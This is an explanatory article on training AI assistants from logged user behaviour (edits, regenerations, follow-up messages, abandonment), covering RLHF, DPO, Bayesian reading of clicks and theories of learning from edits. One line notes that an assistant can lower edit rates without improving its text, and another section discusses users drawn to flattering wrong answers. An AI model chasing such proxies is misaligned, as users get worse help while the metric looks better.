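# User edits, regenerations and follow-up messages as evidence of what users prefer

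## How user behavior becomes a preference label

After an AI assistant responds, a user might edit the draft before sending it, click a button to regenerate the response, send a follow-up message to complain or say thanks, or close the window. The company that runs the assistant can log these actions, and a developer can treat each one as a label on the response that came before it. The developer then trains the assistant on these labels so that later responses resemble the ones users seemed to like.

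A log records what a person did shortly after reading a response. A developer would rather know the person's informed interest, meaning what would serve the person by their own standards if they knew the relevant facts, including how things turned out. The main question about this kind of data is how far logged behavior reflects that interest and how far it reflects only a momentary reaction.

### How assistants learn from human judgments

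An assistant is built on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on web text makes the model good at continuing text, which is a different skill from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a training method that narrowed this gap and that later work still uses as its starting point.

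Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

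A reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a single score, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and when the scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant toward responses that score highly. It also penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because the scores are reliable only for responses like those in the comparisons.

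*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the other, adjusting more when the model ranks the two incorrectly. The model's own probabilities, relative to those of a frozen reference copy, replace the reward model's score.

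The formula is the same whether a preference pair comes from a paid worker or a usage log.

### The person who asked and the person paid to judge

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors like these are hired annotators, people paid to compare or score responses to requests that are usually not their own. The requester is the person who asked for the response and needs it.

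OpenAI's annotators worked largely on prompts from its customers. They had to guess what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so the two may have had different things in mind. Annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which shows that they read the prompts in similar ways, but they may still have misread what customers wanted. The team also began by asking annotators to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how customers would use the text.

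A user who requests a response has much less to guess than a hired annotator. Someone who asks for an email, for example, knows who it is for and what happened the last time they wrote to that person, and they bear the consequences of a bad draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that people who correct a draft before using it produce feedback in the course of their own work, whereas a developer has to pay people to rank responses.

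Users do not set out to label responses. They receive no labeling instructions, usually see only one response at a time, and stop once the result is good enough for their immediate purpose. Gao and colleagues add that users may not be fully aware of their own preferences, or may fail to put them into the prompt. A developer has to infer these latent preferences, meaning what users want but have not stated.

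### What a log holds and how developers read it

Some products collect explicit feedback through ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Implicit feedback is users' behavior while using an assistant that someone later interprets as a judgment.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, collects both. Under *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub trains on interaction data from individual subscribers and free users from April 24, 2026 unless they opt out. Business and enterprise customers are excluded. The data listed for collection includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you", the code around the cursor and thumbs ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports higher acceptance rates as a result. Acceptance is one of the signals it logs, though, so the result shows that programmers accepted more suggestions but doesn't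 show that the code was better.

Gao and colleagues keep the context, the draft and the user's final text, and compute an edit cost, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. An unedited draft has an edit cost of zero. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a copied response as good but do not count an uncopied response as bad. They argue that people copy useful factual answers into their notes but rarely copy conversational replies, however much they liked them.

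Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used a cruder method for chat in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They labeled a response good if the user replied to it and bad if the user quit, which they call a coarse proxy.

A follow-up message, the user's next message after a response, can contain much more information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and points out the fault by replying, "I said YES or NO only."

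| Signal | What the log holds | Usual reading as a label | Does it show what was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The prompt, the draft and the user's final text | The final text is better than the draft; a higher edit cost means a worse draft | Yes, it shows what the user changed, though not why |
| Regeneration (a request, usually by a button, for another response to the same prompt) | The click and both responses | The first response fell short; sometimes, the later one is better | No, only that something was |
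| Acceptance or copying | The click, and often which text the user took | The response was good; no click means unknown or, more riskily, bad | No |
| Follow-up message | The full text of the message | Good, bad or no feedback, depending on the wording | Often, if it contains a correction; a bare "that's wrong" does not |
| Continued use | Whether another message came, and how long it was | The previous response was good | No |
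| Abandonment | The absence of any further message | The last response was bad | No, only that something may have been |

Most rows give at best a positive or negative signal, with no information about what the user liked or disliked. The interpretations in the third column are conventions, and each action has other plausible causes.

### One short exchange and its labels

In a hypothetical case, a property manager asks an assistant in an email program for a message telling a tenant that a plumber will come on Thursday. The assistant writes a draft of 150 tokens. The manager deletes 90 of them, mostly pleasantries, then clicks regenerate and gets a new draft. The manager types "thanks", the assistant answers that it was glad to help, and the manager closes the window.

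A developer could extract all of the following:

- The edit gives a preference pair, with the shortened text over the original draft, and an edit cost of 90. The shortened text could also serve as a model answer for supervised fine-tuning.
- The regeneration gives a negative mark on the original draft and perhaps a second pair, with the new draft over the old.
- The "thanks" gives a positive mark on the new draft.
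- The closed window gives a negative mark on the assistant's parting pleasantry.

The last label is silly, but it follows from the rule that a response with no reply is bad. The label for the "thanks" is also unreliable, because it depends on which rule is used. Under the simplest rule in Pang and colleagues, any reply marks the new draft as good. Several of their other rules, some of which also look for joy or positive sentiment, require a next message of at least five words, so a one-word "thanks" would mark the same draft as bad. They designed these rules for social chat, where a longer reply plausibly means more interest, but someone who has got their email has no reason to write five words.

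The log contains no ranking of the manager's shortened text against the new draft, because none of the rules above compares the two. It may not contain the version the tenant received, and it doesn't record whether anyone was home on Thursday.

### From search clicks to chatbots

Inferring preferences from user behavior is older than chatbots. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, proposed training a search engine on users' clicks because relevance judgments from experts were expensive. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked searchers' eye movements and compared clicks with manual judgments. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A click was hard to interpret as an absolute grade for a page, but clicks gave reasonably accurate evidence, on average, of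 which results users preferred over others. Developers who turn chat logs into preference pairs make much the same assumption about how users respond to a chatbot's answers.

Researchers next built chatbots that learned after release. The one in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) estimated its partner's satisfaction at every turn. When the estimate was high, the partner's next message became an example to imitate. When it was low, the bot apologized and asked what it should have said, and the answer became a second kind of training data. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding both kinds of new data raised the bot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. However, the bot's partners were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, so the experiment offers little evidence about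 people with a need of their own. Pang and colleagues came closer to real use by working with 3.1 million messages that users sent to BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, from August 2022 to January 2023.

### Two public logs: WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so most academic work on follow-up messages has relied on two public collections. Both show how people in 2023 and early 2024 reacted to models far weaker than those of late 2026.

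For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 41% went beyond a single exchange, so most contain no follow-up message.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023. They came from the free website that hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors put the same question to two models and vote for the better answer. The release doesn't include the votes. It contains both comparisons and ordinary chats with one model, although *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes it as all comparisons. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B,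 from the model family that the site offered by default.

Liu and colleagues are right about the larger difference, people's reasons for visiting the site. Zheng and colleagues report that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026), an analysis of 777,453 of the English conversations, treats them as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Someone who poses a riddle to test a model doesn't need the answer, so they are barely a requester in the sense used here. If they reply "wrong", they may be closer to an unpaid annotator.

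WildChat is closer to ordinary use. Its user messages average 296 tokens, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and in a sample of its English conversations, 62% of opening prompts were requests for help with writing. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, revealed a cluster of WildChat users generating prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster about chemistry.

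WildChat's users are not representative of the public. Zhao and colleagues hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and links to it spread on Reddit. They warn that this may have brought in too many coding questions, although coding made up only 7% of the prompts in their sample. The lack of a login may matter more. They suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, twice the share in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

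A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the dataset's daily traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of what looked like non-conversational activity.

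## What a single user action can mean

The same logged click can come from an annoyed user or a curious one. Its usefulness as a preference label depends on how often each cause occurs, which varies between products, tasks and users.

### Why people regenerate

Users may ask for another response because the first was bad or because an error kept them from seeing one. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes regenerating regularly because of server errors. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse, though the user had seen only an error message before it. A second post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, reports the same problem with network errors and adds that people might think the question is about speed. A developer who stores these answers without recording the errors will end up counting server problems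 for or against the model.

Other people regenerate because they want variety. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The interviewees routinely sampled several responses to one prompt, often five to ten, to "get a feel" for the range. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times. These are specialists' habits, but *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found something similar among users of image generators. Some popular prompts had each been repeated more than 100 times by a single user, perhaps to explore the random variation. A rule that treats every repeat as a rejection would record over 100 rejections from such a user, who may have liked the images.

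### How strongly a regeneration points to a defect

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response was defective once the user has regenerated it. With D for a defective response and R for a regeneration:

P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) / [P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the share of responses that are defective. P(R | D) is how often users regenerate a defective response, and P(R | not D) is how often they regenerate a good one.

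In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are defective. Users regenerate 30% of the defective responses and 5% of the good ones, which makes 60 and 40 regenerations. A regenerated response therefore has a 60/100, or 0.60, probability of being defective. Now suppose the users are writing fiction and regenerate 25% of the good responses to see what else comes up. There are then 200 regenerations of good responses and still 60 of defective ones, so the probability falls to 60/260, or 0.23. The developer learns almost nothing from a regeneration in this case, because any response already had a 0.20 probability of being defective.

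Even in the first case, the absence of a click is weak evidence. Users left 900 responses alone, and 140 of those were defective, so the estimated probability of a defect drops only from 0.20 to about 0.16.

| Invented case | Defective responses | Regenerated if defective | Regenerated if good | Probability of a defect after a regeneration | Probability of a defect after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
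| Ordinary requests | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Creative writing | 20% | 30% | 25% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary requests, better model | 10% | 30% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The last row matters because models have improved. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had four newer models answer 2,000 prompts from WildChat. An AI annotator found failures in 41.7% of the original responses and in under 10% of the new ones. If users had kept regenerating 30% of defective responses and 5% of the others, the probability that a regenerated response was defective would have been 0.81 at the old failure rate and less than 0.40 at the new one. Users' habits probably change, though, since people who are used to good responses may reject what they once accepted.

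A developer who wants to use regenerations as a training reward needs these rates but can't get them from clicks alone. Someone has to check a sample of responses, including ones that nobody regenerated, and count the defects.

### Rephrasing in a chat and in a gallery

When a user repeats a request in different words, it naturally suggests that the assistant misunderstood, but there can be other reasons. The same ambiguity came up earlier in search engines. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that a long session with many queries could come from someone who can't find what they need or from someone who is looking around on purpose.

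A chatbot's user may also work out what they want only after seeing a response. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models this case with a user who asks for a poem about an animal, gets one featuring a dog, and realizes that they want a pet, which they couldn't have asked for beforehand. If they don't yet know that they want a cat, they can only ask for another type of pet, and asking them which type won't help. The first poem helped them discover a preference, so a rule that marks it as bad because their next message asks for something different penalizes the assistant for a helpful response.

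In practice, people drift from what they set out to do in a conversation. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared programmers' prompts with the intention they had stated. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, more than half of the prompts didn't match that intention. The drift usually began with the second prompt, and people who set out to debug drifted least.

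After a user changes their mind, the assistant can still be at fault for what comes next. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, converted standard test tasks into conversations in which the request unfolds or changes, and models did substantially worse than when the request stayed fixed. So if a user rephrases a request twice, the first rephrasing may be a new idea and the second a fair complaint that the assistant ignored it.

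Adobe's design tool, Adobe Express, has a gallery where people search for templates and an AI assistant they can instruct by chat. Both use the same search system and serve the same user population. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2027) analyzed production sessions from August 2026 and found a reformulation rate of 44.4% in the chat and 33.1% in the gallery.

Users reformulate more often in the chat than in the gallery, but Liang and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the chat the worse product, because the two rates measure different behavior. Someone who types a new query in the gallery didn't find a relevant template, while a chat user can already see a finished design and mostly wants to change it, with requests such as "make it bluer".

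That reading is plausible, but they infer it from how the assistant works. The assistant searched for templates on only 0.31% of prompts, so most chat reformulations can't be complaints about search results. Users could still be complaining about the design, for instance if they had already asked for blue. The gap also appears only in the chat. Across all uses of the assistant, including requests made inside the editor, the rate was 31.2%, slightly below the gallery's.

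### Leaving, and saying nothing

Search companies used to count a query without a click as a failure. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, use the term "good abandonment" for cases where users click nothing but are satisfied, for example because the results page already showed the answer. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had left, both at the moment of leaving and in a survey afterward. Satisfaction was a common reason, and one abandonment in five had nothing to do with whether the searcher was satisfied.

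Good abandonment, where users leave because they have what they needed, is more likely with chatbots because they are designed to answer directly. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) makes this point about search tools that write their own answers, noting that people may leave with the answer without giving any positive feedback.

In the Microsoft study *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed 6,904 search queries, at a time when results pages increasingly included AI-written answers. At least two judges assessed each one, using the clicks, the time spent on each page and a video of the session. They judged 93.5% of the 5,009 queries that led to a click to be successful, and 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned ones.

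By Bayes' rule, abandonment can be evidence of failure even when most abandoned queries succeeded. In this sample, users abandoned 73% of the queries that failed and 18% of those that succeeded. But far more queries succeeded than failed, so labeling every abandoned query "bad" would have been wrong more often than right.

The percentages don't describe Microsoft's traffic as a whole, because Hwang and colleagues deliberately oversampled mobile sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret. The judges also inferred success from the searchers' behavior, and nobody asked the searchers whether they had succeeded.

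Context helps somewhat. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on scrolling, reading time and later reformulations. On abandoned queries, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for an older rule for abandonment.

Some sessions recorded as abandoned were successful. Liang and colleagues report a 59.5% abandonment rate for Adobe's chat, but when a user leaves the chat to export a finished design, the system logs the export under a different session. The abandonment rate therefore includes some users who got what they came for.

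Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who says nothing about a bad response may not have noticed that it was bad. Potts and Sudhof had an AI model annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users accepted a confident wrong answer, and others got a plausible response to a question slightly different from the one they had asked.

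Most of the sampled conversations contain only one user message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any overt sign is 50%, compared with 79% overall. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway. Satisfied users leave in the same way, so the count depends on the AI annotator having judged the response correctly. They also report that most failures of the newer models remain invisible, but that result is almost guaranteed because no user saw those models' responses.

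### What else the user could have done

Each of these cases turns on what the person might have done instead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general theory around this idea. They wrote about robots, but the theory applies to any system that learns from behavior. It treats an action as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has written down, and it assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. To interpret an action, a developer has to specify:

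- the option set C, meaning everything the person could have done;
- a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the outcome it leads to;
- a number β for how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

If r is the value of an outcome to the person, the probability that they choose option c is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum over every option c′ in C of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

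When two responses are the only options and β equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. The learner starts with a probability for each set of values the person might hold, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that would have made the observed choice likely.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who switches off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so they must have preferred a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, a user who closes a chat window preferred leaving to continuing, and continuing has little to offer once they have their answer. The user wasn't choosing between the response they got and a better one.

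The evidence a click provides depends on the other options in the menu. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a chat tool whose regenerate icon offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". Suppose a developer thinks a user is equally likely to find a draft too long or to dislike something else about it. Both kinds of user have β equal to 1 and the same invented values of 1 for keeping the draft and 2 for trying again. If those are the only options, both click "Try Again" 73% of the time, so the click is no evidence of whether length was the problem.

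If users also have a "More Concise" button, worth 3 to the user who finds the draft too long and 1 to the other, the first user clicks "Try Again" only 24% of the time, compared with 58% for the second. A click on "Try Again" then lowers the probability that length was the problem from 0.50 to 0.30, because "More Concise" was the better choice for someone who wanted a shorter draft.

The options an interface offers also change how people behave. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) compared users of two image generators, Pick-a-Pic and Stable Diffusion. When a Pick-a-Pic user rated an image, the site automatically generated another from the same prompt, and its users tried fewer distinct prompts than Stable Diffusion users did. The interface may not explain the whole difference, because the two sites may have attracted different people. Still,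 developers should expect click rates to change when they move a button.

Jeon and colleagues also note that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, and that the kind of feedback a person chooses is informative. In chat, a user with low expectations may accept a draft that another user would regenerate. A user who regenerates could have typed a correction instead, and perhaps didn't because they couldn't name the fault or explaining it would have taken too long.

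These inferences depend on correctly identifying which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger bag concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, a wrong assumption about the options often made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what the person preferred. A developer who treats every unedited draft as approved takes a similar risk, because some users will have been too rushed to consider editing.

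### When watching cannot separate bias from preference

Reward-rational choice allows for random mistakes, but not systematic ones. Some users object to correct answers, and some keep returning to a style of response that serves them badly. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an observer could detect such a bias by watching what a user does.

In their model a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of success. The user updates their beliefs sensibly after each result but may perceive the result wrongly. The observer sees only the picks. With a fixed bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that truly succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability:

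ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose the options are two styles of advice that work 80% and 40% of the time. A user who recognizes every success but mistakes half the failures for successes (u = 1, v = 0.5) perceives success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user for whom the two styles really work 90% and 70% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs, is exactly as likely as the first user to make any given sequence of picks. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the picks can tell the two users apart better than a coin flip, however many picks are recorded, and standard classifiers scored 50% in their simulations.

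In that example, the user still favors the style that works better. The preference reverses if failures feel like successes more often than real successes do, as might happen when wrong answers are flattering and correct ones are unwelcome. If 30% of successes and 70% of failures feel like successes (u = 0.3, v = 0.7), the better style appears to work 38% of the time and the worse one 54%, so the user comes to favor the worse one. Their log then looks the same as the log of a user for whom that style really does work better.

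Intervention can help detect confirmation bias. The more a biased user believes in an option, the more of its failures they discount, so they can lock onto a poor option permanently. The observer can test for this by making the favored option fail several times in a row, because a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given it up. In simulations, 16 rounds of forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which waited for the user to pick the option unprompted, took 27 rounds.

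The impossibility proof and the remedy cover different biases. For confirmation bias, Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching users without intervening might be enough. For a fixed bias, developers learn nothing from forced failures if the user always recognizes a failure (v = 0), and nobody yet knows which interventions would work for other values of v. Biechy and colleagues didn't test any of this on people. They accept that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they say developers should never fabricate outcomes. They would limit such tests to low-stakes settings where users have consented and can check the evidence themselves.

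The proof also assumes an observer who sees only actions. In the same simulations, an observer who could see the outcomes did learn which users were biased. A chat log usually includes the response, so a developer can run the code or check a fact. But the results of advice or an email mostly come after the user has left, and a longer record of clicks can't make up for not seeing them.

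## Three ways to train a model on an edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to train a model on logged user edits and try to work out when each should succeed.

### One edit, three signals

Each log entry has a context x (the request and anything else the assistant could see), the assistant's draft y and the user's final text y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ equals y. The developer has n entries, numbered by i, and wants to train a policy π, a model that gives each response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that wrote the drafts, before this training.

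One option is imitation, meaning supervised fine-tuning with users' final texts as the model answers. Training looks for the policy that maximizes:

(1/n) × sum over i of log π(y′_i | x_i)

The draft doesn't appear in this formula. It does appear if the developer treats the edit as a preference pair, in which y′ beats y, and trains with DPO. The quantity to maximize is then:

(1/n) × sum over i of log σ( β × log[π(y′_i | x_i) / π_ref(y′_i | x_i)] − β × log[π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i)] )

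Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each ratio shows how much more likely a text has become since training began. The setting β controls how close the model stays to π_ref. It is unrelated to the β that measured a person's reliability in reward-rational choice.

The third signal is the edit cost, c_i. The developer first fits a cost model f, which predicts how much users will change a given draft, by minimizing its squared error:

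(1/n) × sum over i of (f(x_i, y_i) − c_i)²

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that minimizes the following, averaged over the logged requests and over responses y drawn from π:

f̄(x_i, y) + β × log[π(y | x_i) / π_ref(y | x_i)]

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from π_ref. f̄ is a pessimistic version of the cost model f. Many cost models fit the log about equally well, and f̄ takes the highest cost any of them predicts. Otherwise, the policy could settle on drafts whose predicted cost is low only because no user has edited anything like them. Computing f̄ is impractical for a language model, and Misra and colleagues never ran this third method.

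Suppose the assistant drafts "I hope this email finds you well. The meeting is Thursday." and the user deletes the first sentence. Misra and colleagues divide the number of changes by the length of the draft. The user removed 7 of 11 words, so the edit cost is 7/11, or 0.64. (Their software also counts full stops, which would make it 8/13, or 0.62.)

Imitation makes "The meeting is Thursday." a more likely response to that request, but the training data don't show that the user rejected the pleasantry. DPO uses both versions. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.50 that the user prefers the short version. If training doubles the probability of the short version and halves that of the draft, and β is 0.5, the figure rises to 0.67. The cost model gets only the number 0.64, from which it can learn that the user changed more than half of the draft but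 not which words.

The methods also treat unedited drafts differently. Imitation reinforces them and the cost model records a zero, but a model trained with DPO learns nothing from them, because the two terms cancel when y′ equals y. DPO can therefore waste a lot of data. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) trained on human corrections of machine translations, and 57% of its English–Russian examples contained no correction.

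### The balance equation

To predict how well each method works, Misra and colleagues need a description of how people edit. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and c(x, y) for the average edit cost of y. The best policy, π*, minimizes the average edit cost plus the drift penalty, which works out to:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theory for imitation and DPO rests on an assumption called the balance equation, which must hold for any two texts y and y′:

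q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the best policy is three times as likely to write y′ as y, a user given y is three times as likely to edit it into y′ as a user given y′ is to edit it into y. Users therefore tend to move text toward what the best policy would write.

The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few steps. A pair containing y and y′ can enter the log in two ways. Either the assistant wrote y and the user changed it to y′, which has probability π_ref(y | x) × q(y′ | x, y), or the assistant wrote y′ and the user changed it to y, which has probability π_ref(y′ | x) × q(y | x, y′). The probability that y′ is the preferred text is the first product divided by the sum of the two. The balance equation allows π* to replace q in both products. Substituting the formula for π* then cancels π_ref and Z, which leaves:

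P(y′ preferred to y) = σ( (c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β )

If an email with the pleasantry has an average edit cost of 0.6, the version without it has an average of 0.1, and β is 0.5, the shorter version is the preferred text in 73% of the pairs that contain both. DPO assumes preferences of this form, so the derivation justifies using DPO on edits, even though the user wrote one of the two texts.

"Best" here means only that, apart from the drift penalty, π* is the policy whose drafts users change least. An assistant can reduce editing without improving the text.

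### What each method needs

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of producing the single best response in one edit. From this and the balance equation they prove that one round of editing shrinks the distance between the drafts and π* to at most 1 − γ of what it was. (The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses.)

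A model that imitates edited texts can therefore keep an error that more data won't remove. If γ is 0.8, up to 20% of the original distance may remain, and if γ is 0.05, up to 95% may. If a user fixes the greeting of an email but leaves a rambling paragraph in place, imitation trains the model to write that paragraph. In a preference pair, both texts contain the paragraph, so the comparison gives it little or no credit. Someone else's edit may show that it was a fault.

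| Method | Does its theorem need the balance equation? | Other main requirement | Error that can remain with unlimited edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Yes | None for the bound, but it is only useful if users often reach the best text in one edit or the drafts were already close to it | Up to a multiple of (1 − γ) × the original distance |
| DPO | Yes | Coverage: a policy that is accurate on the logged pairs must also be accurate on pairs that include its own responses | None |
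| Edit cost | No | π_ref must sometimes write what π* would, and the cost must be simple enough to learn | None |

All three theorems also assume that the model is capable of matching π*.

The guarantee for DPO doesn't contain γ, and Misra and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust to partial edits. But one step of their proof is doubtful. It treats each user's final text as a fresh draw from π*, unaffected by the draft, as if the user started over every time. This doesn't follow from the balance equation, though it is true of the paper's one worked example of a user who satisfies the equation. Partial edits can hurt DPO even without γ in the guarantee, because when users change only a few words, the log mostly compares nearly identical texts, which makes coverage harder to achieve.

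Repeating imitation can reduce the distance that remains after the first round. After each round, the new model writes drafts, users edit them, and the developer trains it on those edits. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.2, about a third of it is left after five rounds. Misra and colleagues prove that this process converges but did not try it.

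### Coactive learning

Misra and colleagues write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, but an older theory covers much of the same ground. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that shows a user an object y, such as a search ranking or a translation, and gets back a slightly better one, ȳ. The user never has to produce the best possible object, y*, or give anything a grade. The theory requires only that:

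U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

U is an object's worth to the user. α is the minimum share (above 0 and at most 1) of the possible improvement that the user achieves, and ξ is an allowance for mistakes. If a draft is worth 2, the best text is worth 10, and α is 0.25, then an edit without mistakes must be worth at least 4.

Their simplest algorithm describes each object with a list of numerical features, φ, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. It shows the user the object with the highest score and then adds φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to the weights. If one feature counts pleasantries, deleting "I hope this email finds you well" lowers the weight of that feature by one. After T rounds, the average gap in worth between the best object and the one shown is at most:

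(1 / (αT)) × (sum over t of ξ_t) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here t is the round number, w* is the user's true weights, and R is the largest norm a feature vector can have. The second term falls toward zero for any α, so small improvements slow learning without limiting how good the system can become. Mistakes are more serious because, if users keep making them at the same rate, the first term does not fall toward zero, and a small α magnifies it.

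Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption on data from 16 students who had answered questions using Google. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the ranking, and five assessors judged which pages were relevant. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the two rankings tied because the clicks had not changed the order.

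In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models, with DPO in place of the weighted sum. They simulated the user with a model they had already trained on the task. The assistant improved even when this model rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the assistant kept improving when about 40% of the pairs had the worse response marked as preferred. GPT-4 preferred the trained summarizer to the original in 67% of comparisons when the feedback was minimal improvements, and in 56% when it was choices between two of the model's own responses. These results suggest that DPO can learn from small and unreliable improvements, as long as someone keeps improving the current model's drafts.

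### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks, writing emails and summarizing articles. They adapted both from Gao and colleagues, who had built them for CIPHER, a method that describes a user's preferences in words. A small Llama model wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. For each type of article, the user had a list of preferences, such as bullet points and brevity, but the assistant was shown neither the list nor the type.

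A strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on the list. A weak user edited each draft to satisfy only a random selection of them. Each kind of user edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for training. At test time, every method produced 200 drafts for a strong user, even if it had learned from a weak one. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds.

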